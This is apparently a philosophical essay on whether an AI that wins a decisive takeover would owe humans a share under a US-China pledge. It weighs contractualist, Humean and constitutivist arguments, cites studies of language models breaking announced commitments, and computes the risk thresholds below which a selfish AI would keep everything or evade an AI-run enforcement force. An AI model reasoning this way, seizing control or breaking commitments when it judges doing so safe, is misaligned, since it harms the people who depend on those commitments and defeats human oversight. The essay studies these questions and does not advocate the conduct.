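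This coincidence should not be given much weight. The answer is the same for eight humans as for eight billion, because complaints are never added together, and that seems wrong. Anyone who gave extra weight to the complaints of the worse-off would want humans to have more than half. And for each unit it shared, an AI that valued every unit equally would lose a whole unit while each human gained a tiny fraction of one, so the AI's objection would always be stronger. Scanlon would reply that the test ignores one individual's unusual tastes and uses generic reasons, meaning what people in a certain position usually have reason to want, but nobody knows what an AI victor usually has reason to want.

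### What the agreement could still do

Even if the AI would owe a share without the agreement, the agreement could still specify how much it owes and to whom, because the duty to share is vague about both. Without that role, the agreement might seem as pointless as a promise not to kill.

Drivers have a natural duty not to crash into each other, but that duty doesn't determine which side of the road they should use. A tourist in Britain has to drive on the left even though she never agreed to the rule, because the rule specifies how to carry out a duty she already has. A sharing agreement might do the same for an AI victor by setting each power's share at 2,500 units. Without the agreement, the AI would still owe something, but it would have to choose the amounts and recipients itself.

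The comparison gives the signatories only limited support. The tourist has to follow the local rule because everyone else follows it and she could kill someone by breaking it, whereas an AI that gave each power 2,400 units wouldn't kill anyone. The exact figure would matter mainly if people had made plans based on it or would fight over the shares without it.

An agreement can also set the amount an AI owes only within the range that the duty leaves open. If a fair share is between 1,000 and 5,000 units, the agreement can fix it at 5,000, but if the AI owes only 18, two governments can't raise this to 5,000 by writing it down. The choice of recipients is a bigger problem, because humans in general have a claim to help and most of them live in neither the United States nor China. Rawls doesn't allow principles of justice to contain proper names or "rigged definite descriptions". A deal that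 names two governments is still a good contract, but it is an incomplete statement of what an AI owes to humanity.

The agreement could also serve as a record of what people thought was fair. An AI could look for this in philosophy or tax law, or ask the people who were still alive. But people who have just lost everything will probably ask for as much as they can get, whereas the signatories chose their terms when any of them might have had to pay. Without the agreement, the AI would lack some evidence that it couldn't easily replace. However, this evidence is about fairness between the signatories, who didn't know which of them would win but did know that none of them was the AI.

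Lastly, people may have relied on the agreement. Suppose a signatory spent 3 of its 10 units on pensions, confident that it would receive 2,500 later. The AI didn't encourage this, but might still have to take it into account. A dam keeper who sees campers on the riverbed shouldn't open the gates, even if someone else's map marked the place as safe. Without the agreement, the signatory would still have its 3 units, so the agreement has increased the harm the AI would do by refusing to pay. That supports a claim for about 3 units, or for whatever keeps the pensioners out of poverty, but not for 2,500.

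People also shouldn't be able to increase what the AI owes through careless reliance. In an example of Scanlon's, a city has to remove hazardous waste and warns everyone to stay indoors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a citizen, Curious, who climbs over the barriers to look and damages her lungs. She can't expect the city to pay her medical bills, since it did enough to let her avoid the danger. Signatories who knew that an AI victor might not pay, and spent the money anyway, are in a similar position. The pensioners have a better case, because they may never have heard the warning.

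### Dworkin's painting

A simpler argument seems to support holding the AI to the exact terms. Before anyone knew who would win, an AI that disliked risk as much as the two powers did would have been glad to join an agreement that also gave it a share if it lost. Perhaps it should keep to the terms it would have accepted.

Dworkin made the standard objection in 1973, while discussing Rawls's original position, the imaginary meeting where people choose principles of justice from behind the veil of ignorance. A hypothetical contract, he said, is "no contract at all". Suppose that on Monday he didn't know the value of his painting and would have sold it for $100. On Tuesday he finds out that it is valuable. It wouldn't be fair for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the ground that he would have accepted that price on Monday.

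He distinguishes antecedent interest, which depends on what someone knows at the time, from actual interest, which depends on how things turn out. Before a race, it might be in your antecedent interest to sell a ticket on a long shot for twice what you paid. That doesn't make it fair for someone to take the ticket from you at that price when the horse is about to win. An AI victor is like a ticket holder whose horse has already won. A contract actually made before the race would still bind a side that later wanted to escape it, but an imagined contract wouldn't, because nobody made it.

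Dworkin allows that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding may give him a transfusion if there is every reason to think he would agree. But the doctor may do so because the man's wishes at that moment support the transfusion. An AI victor can consent or refuse for itself, and it may now wish to keep everything.

The objection defeats the argument from hypothetical agreement, but not the duty to share. In another of Dworkin's examples, two people playing poker discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One suggests throwing in the hand. The other refuses because he is about to win, although before the game he would certainly have agreed to a rule that such hands be thrown in. Dworkin thinks that pointing this out is just a way of saying that the rule is so fair and sensible that only someone with an immediate interest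 in refusing would refuse. The player should throw in the hand because the rule is fair. Returning 18 units to people who would otherwise go hungry seems just as obviously fair. Handing over half of the stars is much more open to dispute, and the fact that the AI would once have agreed to it doesn't settle the matter.

Rawls says that once we have the full set of principles, we can forget about the original position and apply them like any others. *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (2000), which defends contract theories of this kind, treats the social contract tradition as an approach to justification. Showing that a principle is justified is different from holding someone to a bargain. Dworkin's painting is also less of a problem for Scanlon, who doesn't ask anyone to forget who they are. The AI may know that it has won when it considers each principle, as long as its reasons for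 rejecting the principle are reasonable.

### Hume's weaker creatures

Hume raised a more worrying possibility for humans in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures who lived among people but were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist or retaliate. He thought the "laws of humanity" would require people to treat these creatures gently, but people would not owe them justice. The creatures could own nothing, since they would keep their possessions only as long as people let them. Hume believed that rules of justice exist because they are useful, and that the strong would have no use for rules protecting such creatures.

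After an AI victory, humans could be the weak creatures. The AI would then owe them gentle treatment, perhaps including food, space and freedom from torment. It wouldn't owe them 2,500 units as their property, and it could take back whatever it gave them.

Rawls can't easily reject this, because he adopts most of Hume's account. He says justice has a role only under certain conditions, including moderate scarcity and a rough similarity of powers, so that "no one among them can dominate the rest". An AI victor dominates the rest, so the more generous duty of justice is hard to defend. The duties to help people and not to be cruel could still apply, since they resemble Hume's laws of humanity.

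Hume's own examples are a reason to be careful with his conclusion. He thought that humans plainly stand in this relation to animals. But he also wrote that Europeans' superiority over American Indians had "tempted" them to imagine the same relation there, and to abandon justice and even humanity. People who feel strong evidently misjudge who is too weak to have rights, and the weak can't count on gentle treatment. An AI might judge humans' weakness accurately, however, so this isn't a complete answer.

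*Hume on Resentment* points out that the weak creatures can still resent their inferior status, even though their masters don't feel the effects. It also distinguishes being a party to the conventions of justice from benefiting from them. A baby can inherit a house without having helped make the rules of property. If several AI systems of similar strength kept such rules among themselves, the rules could protect humans as well, but a single AI victor would have no equals to make rules with.

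Nussbaum (2003), in *Beyond the Social Contract*, argues against the requirement of rough equality. She describes Sesha, a woman in her late twenties who loves music and pretty dresses but will never walk, talk or read, and who needs other people to wash, dress and feed her. A theory that starts from a bargain among rough equals can consider Sesha only after the basic institutions are in place. Nussbaum thinks this is a serious flaw, because Sesha is a citizen with a claim to justice. Most people who live long enough will also come to depend heavily on others. If Sesha has a claim on her fellow citizens even though she is weaker than they are, humans could likewise have a claim on an AI that is stronger than they are.

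This seems right, but Nussbaum applies her argument to animals too, so an AI could ask humans why they want a kind of justice that they don't give to chickens. Chakrabarti (2025) anticipates this complaint in a letter asking future AI systems to spare humanity. Chakrabarti mostly appeals to the AI's own interests, but replies here that humanity is a work in progress and that many people have opposed factory farming and slavery, and concedes that this reply is inadequate. Still, a bad record doesn't cancel a claim to help. For example, passers-by should throw a rope to a cruel farmer who has fallen down a well.

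Nussbaum's approach would also change what the AI owes. She criticises Rawls for measuring people's positions by wealth and income, and prefers to look at their capabilities, or what they are able to do and be. Humans might live well on far less than 5,000 units, or receive all 5,000 and still have a serious complaint if the AI gave them no say in how the world is run.

### Gauthier and mutual advantage

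David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) limits morality even more sharply, to the kinds of cooperation that self-interested people would find mutually advantageous. Nussbaum begins a lecture with his remark that talk of enabling handicapped people to live productive lives is a euphemism when the services they need "exceed any possible products".

On Gauthier's theory, if human workers could raise an AI victor's holdings from 10,000 units to 10,100, the two sides would divide only the extra 100. If humans cost the AI more than they produced, there would be nothing to divide. Gauthier forbids people to improve their own position by worsening that of others, but only between people who mean to cooperate, and the AI might not mean to. On this theory, the signatories needed to bargain while the AI could still gain something from them.

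Rawls gives a good reason to reject this as an account of fairness. In an example he takes from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, Matthew, a trumpeter, and Luke, a pianist, must divide the evenings on which they play. Matthew would rather they both played at once than neither did, while Luke would prefer silence. This gives Matthew a stronger threat, so Braithwaite's method awards him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls then imagines that Matthew is a drummer and Luke a violinist, and that Matthew doesn't care whether Luke plays. The same method now lets Matthew play whenever he likes. An AI that didn't care whether humans had anything would be in the drummer's position, and it would be strange if that indifference made it fair for the AI to keep everything.

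Gauthier could answer that he at least tries to give selfish agents a reason to behave well, which Rawls and Nussbaum don't. But whether moral reasons apply to an agent that cares about nobody is a separate question from whether its conduct is fair. A theory that offers Sesha nothing gives a poor answer to the question about fairness.

### Terms that the AI had no part in setting

The AI may have claims as well as duties. The signatories settled the terms without it, and some look unfair. Under the basic pledge, an AI that wins has to hand over half of what it holds but would get nothing if it lost.

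The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case. Jeb is an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path, never flies and wants nothing that aeroplanes bring. Debris from a plane kills him. Even before the accident, Jeb could object to a rule that exposed him to risk for no benefit. An AI that must pay if it wins and receives nothing if it loses could object for the same reason. A sharing rule that excluded it merely because it was a machine might also fail to respect it, much as a rule that distributes benefits by race fails to respect people. In *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, Darwall quotes Scanlon's view that a person could reasonably reject an argument "that gave his well-being no weight".

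All this assumes that an AI can have a claim to fair treatment. Rawls thought that citizens need the capacity for a sense of justice, which means acting on fair principles out of commitment and not just when it suits them. *Artificial Persons* (2026) interprets this as requiring a reliable disposition, whatever the AI feels, if anything. An AI could then qualify if it kept to fair principles even when breaking them would benefit it. The AI with the best claim to take part in the negotiations would therefore be one that could be trusted to share afterwards, and keeping everything would be evidence against an AI's claim.

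If the AI has no welfare, the fairness objection is much weaker. The earlier arithmetic also changes, because the humans' gains would not have to be weighed against a loss of welfare to the AI, so there would be no reason to stop at half. Contractualists accept reasons other than welfare, so the AI might still have some objection, but it is hard to see why that objection would justify keeping thousands of units that no one else could use.

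If the AI does have claims, unfair terms may reduce what it owes without eliminating it. Rawls says that nobody can have an obligation to an unjust institution, but natural duties don't depend on institutions in this way. Suppose the passengers in a lifeboat divide the water while one of them is asleep. When he wakes up, he can object to his ration and ask for a new division, but he isn't entitled to drink all the water. Similarly, an AI could argue that humans should get 3,000 units instead of 5,000, and it might be right, but it would still owe them the 3,000.

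## The view that such an AI could have only instrumental reasons

An AI victor might work through every argument for sharing, find no mistake in any of them, and still see no reason to hand anything over. On this view, it needn't have overlooked anything. The argument has three steps:

1. An agent has a reason to do something only if doing it connects with something the agent cares about.
2. An AI can be extremely intelligent and care about nothing that humans value.
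3. Such an AI would therefore have a reason to honour a sharing agreement only where that served its own goals.

Suppose an AI victor's only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. It would have a reason to give away 5,000 units if doing so would protect a reputation it needed to keep counting. Otherwise it would do better to spend the units on checking the count.

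### Reasons and motives

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended the first step in *Internal and external reasons*. He distinguished two readings of the claim that someone has a reason to do something. On the internal reading, the claim is true only if the act would serve some motive the person has, while on the external reading it can be true whatever the person's motives are. In his example, taken from a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family tell him that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. They know that Owen hates everything about military life, but still insist that there is a reason for him to enlist.

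Williams thought that claims like the family's are false, incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else. He argued that reasons must be able to explain what people do. If family tradition is a reason to enlist, someone could enlist because of it. But the family think the reason exists even while Owen feels no pull towards the army, so the reason alone can't explain anything he does. If he came to believe in it, that could explain his enlisting. But the belief would bring a new motive, and the family would have to show that Owen could reach it by reasoning correctly. His reasoning would need to start from motives he already had, so if he could reach it, the reason was internal all along.

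An agent's internal reasons can differ from what it feels like doing. A man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to drink the petrol. People can also have reasons they don't know about, and imagining an outcome vividly can give them new desires or remove old ones. So the signatories might still persuade an AI victor to share, but they would have to start from something it already cared about.

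Philippa Foot reached a similar conclusion about morality in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972). Immanuel Kant had distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which tell people what to do given what they want, from categorical ones, which apply whatever they want. If you advise a traveller to take a certain train and then learn that she is going somewhere else, you take the advice back. But you don't take back "you shouldn't steal" on learning that the thief wants the money, which seems to show that moral demands are categorical.

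Foot replied that rules of etiquette work the same way. A club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room doesn't apologise on learning that the member is resigning tomorrow and doesn't care about his reputation there. The rule still applies to the member, but he may have no reason to obey it. Moral rules might likewise apply to people without giving them reasons. Foot wrote that someone who rejects morality "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency", because acting irrationally means defeating your own purposes, which villains often don't do. By this standard, the sand-counting AI wouldn't be irrational to keep everything, since sharing would defeat its purpose.

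### Intelligence and goals

The second step is what Bostrom (2012) calls the orthogonality thesis, that how intelligent a mind is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The sand-counter is one of several examples he uses in *The Superintelligent Will*. He also borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be a brilliant planner.

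Critics object that the thesis separates intelligence from values, when the two develop together. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls stories about AI systems that turn the Earth into paperclips highly unrealistic because they assume that this separation is absolute. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which analyses the decisions of AIs and robots in 783 works of science fiction, reports that a language model given the paperclip scenario understood its ethics and what the humans intended. The paper suggests that such results challenge the thesis.

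Language models that understand ethics don't challenge Bostrom's orthogonality thesis much, because understanding ethics is different from caring about it. A con artist also needs to know what people intend and what they think is fair. Bostrom's claim is about which minds are possible, so a few well-behaved models can't refute it. For the same reason, the thesis is little help in predicting which minds developers will actually build. An AI victor will probably descend from systems that learned from human writing, and it might have acquired some human concerns along with the vocabulary.

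The argument therefore shows only that an AI that cares about nothing humans value has only instrumental reasons to share. An AI victor might care about some of the things humans value. Williams counted loyalties, emotional reactions and personal commitments among the things that can give an agent reasons, and he said that a sense of fairness can make it rational to do one's part even when doing so isn't in one's interest. An AI that cared about keeping faith for its own sake would have a non-instrumental reason to keep its promises. Foot thought people could be moral in this way without believing that morality bound everyone. She compared them to volunteers who band together to fight for liberty and justice, and recalled that the people of Leningrad held out through the siege although only their shared devotion to the city stood between them and the Germans.

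### Whether training could produce honour

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect no such volunteers among superintelligent AI systems. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they ask why people ever keep a promise after the other side has done its part and can offer nothing more. A reputation for honesty helps people who deal with each other repeatedly, but the benefits come much later. Natural selection could not easily produce genes that made people keep promises only when their reputation was at stake. An instinctive dislike of cheating was easier to evolve, and it also operates when people would gain by cheating.

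Human honour is therefore a shortcut that happened to suit our ancestors. Developers train AI systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to a model's internal numbers to improve its performance. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this will produce the same shortcut. They think that even if developers rewarded a model for keeping deals, it would end up preferring something only loosely related to keeping them. They compare this to the human taste for sugar and fat, which helped our ancestors survive and reproduce but which people now satisfy with ice cream. An AI with a taste for kept promises might satisfy it by making trillions of trivial promises to copies of itself.

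Yudkowsky and Soares's argument concerns deals the AI itself made. Under a sharing agreement, the AI would have to honour a promise between other people, and human honour doesn't clearly cover such promises. Someone who would never break her own word feels no dishonour when her neighbour breaks his. They also point out that not every culture has expected people to keep deals with strangers, and that Europeans broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist. An AI that copied human honour perfectly might therefore not feel bound by a pledge between two governments. It would need some other motive to keep it, such as loyalty to the company it had taken over or concern for the people who were counting on their shares.

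The obvious reply is that training can draw on what humans have written about honour. Evolution had no books about promising, whereas language models have been trained on many. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that nobody should assume, without further argument, that a superintelligent agent would have only a primitive understanding of morality. The paper describes asking a chatbot whether, if its sole aim were to cure cancer quickly, it would infect everyone alive with tumours to speed up the research. The chatbot refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is reassuring about the model's understanding of morality, but it is weak evidence about how the model would act if it had something to gain.

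In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, would act as they had announced in six simple games. In one game, several players fish a lake whose stock collapses if their total catch is too large. Each model saw what it and the other players had publicly announced, and then privately chose what to do. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. They did so in 72.9% of the cases where they could gain by it without harming the group, but in only 38.4% of the cases where they could gain at the group's expense.

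So the models apparently held back when breaking an announcement would hurt other players. Concern for the group would explain this better than honour, since breaking an announcement is equally dishonest whether or not others suffer. Part of the difference may also come from the games themselves, because some offered only one of these two kinds of opportunity. These models are also weaker than today's best.

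The experimenters assigned the announcements to the models. Shi and colleagues think that models that break assigned commitments would probably break their own too. That may be unfair to the models, since a person might well ignore a promise that someone else had typed on a card in her name. But using assigned announcements makes the experiment more relevant to an AI victor, which would also face a commitment written by someone else. More worryingly, when a second model graded the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements, most of it showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. An AI victor might likewise ignore a sharing agreement without deciding to.

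Usually, only the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) finds that language models haven't learned this rule. Smaller models kept promises even after the right person had released them. Larger models, and those that reason before answering, dropped promises when anyone directly told them they could. Nearly all of the models took a promise up again when a bystander told them to. Most of the tests used a single run with extended reasoning turned off, so the details may change. But a model like this has learned that promises matter without learning that they belong to someone. Even if it started out paying the signatories in full, it might stop because a passer-by said it could.

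These results suggest that training can leave some trace of fair dealing in a model, but they also weigh against much confidence in a future AI's honour. They can't settle what a superintelligence would do. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AI systems may keep deals, especially after training to talk like honourable people, but they expect this to fail as the systems become far more capable. They compare the later system to an adult who feels no duty to keep promises made at the age of four. Testing that prediction would require a superintelligence, which is a problem because the prediction bears on whether to build one.

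### Obligations that don't move anyone

An AI with no reason to share might still have an obligation to, and neither of the two philosophers behind the first step denies this. Foot held that the moral "should" applies even to people indifferent to it. Williams would not assume that "he ought to" means the same as "he has a reason to", and he thought it could be sensible to call an unmoved person cruel or selfish. He objected only to the further claim that such a person must be irrational, which he called "bluff".

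To conclude that the AI owes nothing, one would also have to hold that every obligation gives a reason to whoever has it. Many philosophers hold this, but they usually reject the first step. They think that because people have obligations, and obligations give reasons, some reasons don't depend on what anyone cares about. Philosophers call this view externalism about reasons.

Externalism gets some support from the conclusions that Williams had to accept. He considered someone who needs medicine but has no interest in being healthy. If this person doesn't want to be well at any level, isn't mistaken about any facts, and wouldn't change his mind after any amount of reflection, then Williams thought he has no reason to take the medicine. Externalists think he has an excellent reason that he fails to appreciate. If his health can give him a reason to act even though he doesn't care about it,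 then other people's hunger might give an AI a reason to act even if the AI doesn't care about them.

Foot eventually gave up this view. A forum post, *Furthering Philippa Foot*, quotes a later essay in which she attributed her earlier failures to having taken it for granted "that reasons had to be based on an agent's desires".

Externalists still need to answer Williams's question about what these reasons add. "The AI has a reason to share, although nothing it cares about would lead it to" may mean little more than "it would be better if the AI shared". Perhaps that is enough for an obligation, but it gives the signatories nothing new to say to the AI.

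### Korsgaard and the shmagent

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Christine Korsgaard tried to find an argument that no agent could dismiss. She began with the human ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. Having the impulse doesn't settle that question, so people need principles for choosing among their impulses. Those principles come from how they see themselves, for example as a parent, a doctor or a citizen. Korsgaard argued that living up to such an identity matters because a reflective creature can't act without one. She concluded that anyone who acts for reasons must treat their own humanity, the source of those reasons, as important.

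Korsgaard's argument depends on reflection, not biology, so it could apply to an AI. If an AI victor could ask itself whether counting sand was really worth doing, it would need an answer, and the argument could begin. The argument wouldn't apply to an AI that never asked. Korsgaard thought other animals don't ask such questions, because their attention is fixed on the world and their desires settle what they do. An AI might likewise never question its final goal, while being extremely reflective about everything else.

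Valuing oneself is far from enough to commit one to sharing with anyone. Korsgaard admitted that acting on a principle doesn't by itself make anyone moral, since an egoist acts on a principle too. She also admitted that consistency isn't enough, because it can make me accept that your humanity gives you reasons without making me accept that it gives me any.

Her solution was that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are. She drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that only they could ever understand, because there would be no difference between using its words correctly and merely seeming to. If someone tells you to picture a yellow spot, you can hardly help doing it. She thought other people can enter your reflections and give you reasons in the same way.

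Taking in someone's reason is different from accepting it as one's own, so the argument may not suit language models as well as it seems to, even though people instruct them with words. A chess player can understand exactly why her opponent wants to keep his queen and still capture it. Korsgaard also allowed that alien scientists would share our concepts of "right" and "good", which she saw as names for problems, but might solve those problems differently. An AI victor could sincerely ask what it was right to do with 10,000 units and reach an answer that left humans out.

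Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, made a more general objection. Suppose Korsgaard is right that nobody counts as an agent without certain aims. Someone could reply that he is happy to be a "shmagent", a creature like an agent but without those aims. The rules of chess bind only people who have some reason to play chess. If agency is similar, its rules bind only those who have some reason to be agents, and that reason has to come from something other than agency itself.

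Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replied that a chess player can leave the board and ask whether chess is worth playing, but asking whether agency is worthwhile, and weighing the answer, is already an exercise of agency. Even a person who takes a sleeping pill to give up agency is acting as an agent until the pill works. A shmagent who argues about whether to be an agent is therefore already acting as one.

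This seems a good answer to a shmagent who argues, but a victorious AI could take the power stations without arguing. Ferrero accepts that there can be creatures indifferent to agency, and says only that they don't challenge its authority. They could still harm the people who depended on the power stations. He also doesn't try to show which particular rules follow from agency. Perhaps it commits every agent to very little beyond taking the means to its ends, in which case the sand-counter already does nearly everything agency requires.

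If Korsgaard's whole argument succeeded, an AI victor would have to treat humans as important, which might stop it from starving them. But she said little about what else people owe one another, and the value of humanity alone doesn't establish that the AI must pay 2,500 units to each of two governments.

### Discovering moral truth

Moral realists hold that some acts are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks, and some of them hope that a superintelligence would find out which. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that humans and AI will come to share values. An AI that was a genuine moral agent would then adopt the objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to.

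That requires the AI to act on what it discovers. The same paper says that moral laws differ from physical laws because agents can break them, so an AI could presumably discover a moral law and then break it. Bostrom thinks that even if a full understanding of moral facts would motivate anyone who had it, an AI could be extremely intelligent and still lack whatever faculty that understanding requires. It could also have other desires strong enough to override its moral ones.

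The signatories might not like the moral truth once the AI had found it. It might turn out that promises bind only those who make them, that an AI victor owes people the 18 units that would restore what they had before it won, or that most of the resources should go to animals. Moral realism gives a reason to hope that a superintelligence would do the right thing, but much less reason to think that this would mean following the agreement.

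### Whether an AI can have duties at all

A flood that destroys a village does nothing wrong, because it isn't a moral agent. If the same is true of an AI victor, the question of what it owes doesn't arise. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes two camps in the recent literature. One holds that a sufficiently complex AI system could have the capacities of a moral agent, such as rationality and normative judgment. The other holds that current systems don't qualify because they lack consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons.

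Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, belongs to the second camp. He argues that an agent can be morally responsible only if it can take on commitments, which requires having thoughts that mean something to it and being able to see its actions as its own. People can read the temperature from a thermometer, but the reading means nothing to the thermometer. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken. A woman who intends to keep a promise understands what she has committed herself to and can recognise afterwards if she failed. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer. They calculate probabilities for the next piece of text and pick from them partly at random, and he does not count random selection as choice.

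Part of this argument relies on an incomplete picture of training. Keshet says models learn to predict human text and sample their own output only after training has finished. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own attempts at a task and training makes the successful ones more likely. Describing the machinery also may not settle the matter, since a description of brain cells firing doesn't mention choice either. Keshet considers and rejects a reply of this sort from functionalists, who think that how a system works matters and what it is made of does not. His conclusion covers systems that generate text by sampling, but an AI victor might work quite differently.

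Asking the AI whether it accepts a duty wouldn't help much. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "facsimile problem," which is that it is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training data. Models can also answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints. If an AI says in one conversation that it owes humans a share and denies it in the next, its answers are little evidence that it accepts any duty.

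One way around the problem is to ignore what happens inside the system. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) proposes judging AI systems in morally important roles by whether their behaviour reliably approximates human moral action, without requiring them to understand anything. That is sensible for a company choosing a customer-service chatbot, and signatories need only reliable behaviour to receive their shares. But if an AI kept everything, it would fail the test, and the failure wouldn't show whether it was a moral agent behaving badly or not a moral agent at all.

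*Asymmetric Communication* treats moral standing as a position that people give a system within their practices of holding one another to account, rather than a capacity the system has or lacks. On this view, humans could make an AI a debtor by treating it as one, much as a club makes someone subject to its rules by admitting him. But a victorious AI could stop humans from holding it to account. They might still call it a debtor among themselves, and might be right by their own rules, but it would be hard to distinguish that debt from their resentment of the AI.

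If Keshet is right, responsibility stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use the system. The signatories would then have a complaint against whoever built the AI, who may have nothing left to compensate them with. His conditions also suggest that an AI that can see a commitment as its own is a good candidate for having duties, and such an AI might also come to care about them. A sand-counter that can't question its goal is a poor candidate on both counts, so the AI least likely to share may also be the hardest to blame.

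### What depends on the answer

Suppose the externalists are right, and an AI victor that can have duties owes humans a share. If it keeps everything, it does wrong, and it can't excuse itself by saying it never cared. Survivors would be right to resent it, and any other power that later became strong enough to hold the AI to account would have a real wrong to put right. If Williams is right instead, the survivors could still call the AI cruel, but they couldn't say it had reasoned incorrectly.

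Neither answer would get them any units. Korsgaard herself distinguished the authority of reflection from its power, since people often fail to do what they conclude they should. A sound proof that the AI ought to pay would make the pledge more valuable only if the AI was disposed to act on such proofs.

The dispute could still affect how people prepare. A developer who expects any sufficiently rational AI to reason its way to morality has less reason to worry about its system's goals. If that expectation is wrong, the developer may find out only after the AI has won, when it is too late to change those goals.

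## Whether self-interest would lead an AI to keep an agreement it did not make

An AI victor that cared about nothing humans value might still hand over 5,000 units if keeping them was dangerous or sharing them benefited it. People have proposed many such reasons, from ordinary punishment to deals with beings the AI will never meet. Some may be good reasons for an AI to treat humans well without necessarily being reasons to keep a sharing agreement.

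One way to tell the difference is to suppose that the two powers had never signed the agreement but the rest of history had gone the same way. If the AI would still have just as much reason to share 5,000 units, that reason doesn't come from the agreement. Similarly, a driver who slows down for an icy bend would do so without a speed limit, which makes a difference only to drivers who are worried about the police.

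### How dangerous refusing would have to be

Suppose an AI holds 10,000 units. If it refuses to share, it will lose all but 1 unit with probability *p*. Sharing removes that risk.

An AI that refuses to share has a probability p of ending up with 1 unit and otherwise keeps 10,000, while giving up half leaves it with a certain 5,000. If it values every unit equally, refusing gives it 10,000 × (1 − p) + p units on average, so sharing is better only if p is above about 50%. If its utility is logarithmic (base 10), refusing has an expected utility of 4 × (1 − p), compared with 3.699 for sharing, so sharing is better once p is above 0.301 ÷ 4, or about 7.5%.

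A much smaller danger would be enough to justify a smaller gift. The table includes the 18 units that would restore both powers to what they hold today, and a gift of one billionth.

| What the AI gives up | If it values every unit equally | If its utility is logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Half (5,000 units) | 50% | 7.5% |
| 1% (100 units) | 1% | 0.1% |
| 18 units | 0.18% | 0.02% |
| One billionth | 1 in a billion | 1 in 9 billion |

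*How likely ruin must be before sharing is the better choice.*

These thresholds are on the low side because they are based on the assumption that sharing removes the danger completely. If giving up half only halved the risk, the thresholds in the top row would rise to about 67% and 14%. Sharing could also create danger, since two human powers with 2,500 units each could do the AI far more harm than two powers with 1 unit each.

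The agreement matters only if it moves p, the risk of keeping everything, across a threshold. An AI with logarithmic utility should give up half if that risk is 10% and keep everything if it is 2%, with or without an agreement. The agreement would change its decision if, for example, it raised the risk from 5% to 9% because somebody powerful punishes those who ignore agreements.

### Hobbes's reply to the Foole

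The oldest argument of this kind is about punishment and reputation. In chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (available online as Standard Ebooks' *Of Other Laws of Nature*), Hobbes replies to the Foole, a character who thinks it reasonable to break a covenant whenever he benefits. The Foole finds this especially plausible when the prize is large enough to put a man beyond everyone else's power, which is the kind of prize an AI victor has won.

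Hobbes replies that people should judge an act by what they could foresee, not by how it turned out. Someone who stakes his house on a horse is foolish even if the horse wins. In a state of war, everyone needs allies, and a man who thinks it reasonable to cheat those who help him can join a group only if its members misjudge him, which he can't count on. Hobbes argues similarly against seizing a throne by rebellion. The attempt will probably fail, and if it succeeds, it teaches others to rebel against the new ruler.

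This is good advice for an AI that still needs helpers. But it depends on Hobbes's premise, two chapters earlier in *Leviathan*, that people are roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others. An AI with copies of itself in a thousand data centres might have nothing to fear from plots. If nobody else can rebel, it doesn't matter what others learn from the AI's success.

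Hobbes's Foole proposes to break covenants he made himself, but the AI never made the agreement in question. A possible ally who saw a victorious AI ignore a sharing agreement made by others would learn only that it doesn't keep other people's promises, which is also true of most trustworthy people.

Forethought accepts that sanctions and reputational damage stop mattering once breaking a deal would win a decisive advantage. It therefore suggests that the two powers build something that can punish a winner. Each could put AI systems in charge of retaliation and design them to strike back even when doing so no longer served any purpose. Or they could jointly create an impartial military force, run by AI systems, to enforce the deal on both.

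An AI-run military that can overpower both the United States and China passes the deletion test, since nobody would have built it without the agreement. If it had a 10% chance of ruining an AI that refused to share, an AI with logarithmic utility would have reason to give up half of its resources. However, an AI that controls most of the world's resources has probably already got past this military or taken it over. It might even be the AI that was built to run the military, since that AI is a fairly obvious candidate for victor.

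### Treaties after one side grew strong

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the theory of repeated games to discuss some historical cases of a stronger party deciding whether to keep an old deal with a weaker one. When two parties expect to deal with each other again, each can punish the other later for cheating now. If both know which round is the last, cheating in that round is safe. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the European powers that broke their treaties with Native American tribes were in this position, and that any damage to their reputation wasn't enough to stop them.

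Another of their examples is Mir Jafar, who commanded the army of Bengal in the eighteenth century. The East India Company offered to help him become the province's ruler, and soon afterwards the Company itself effectively ruled Bengal.

They also note exceptions. Some European groups mostly kept their agreements, and some of the tribes they dealt with still exist. Other rulers generously rewarded foreigners who had helped them to power.

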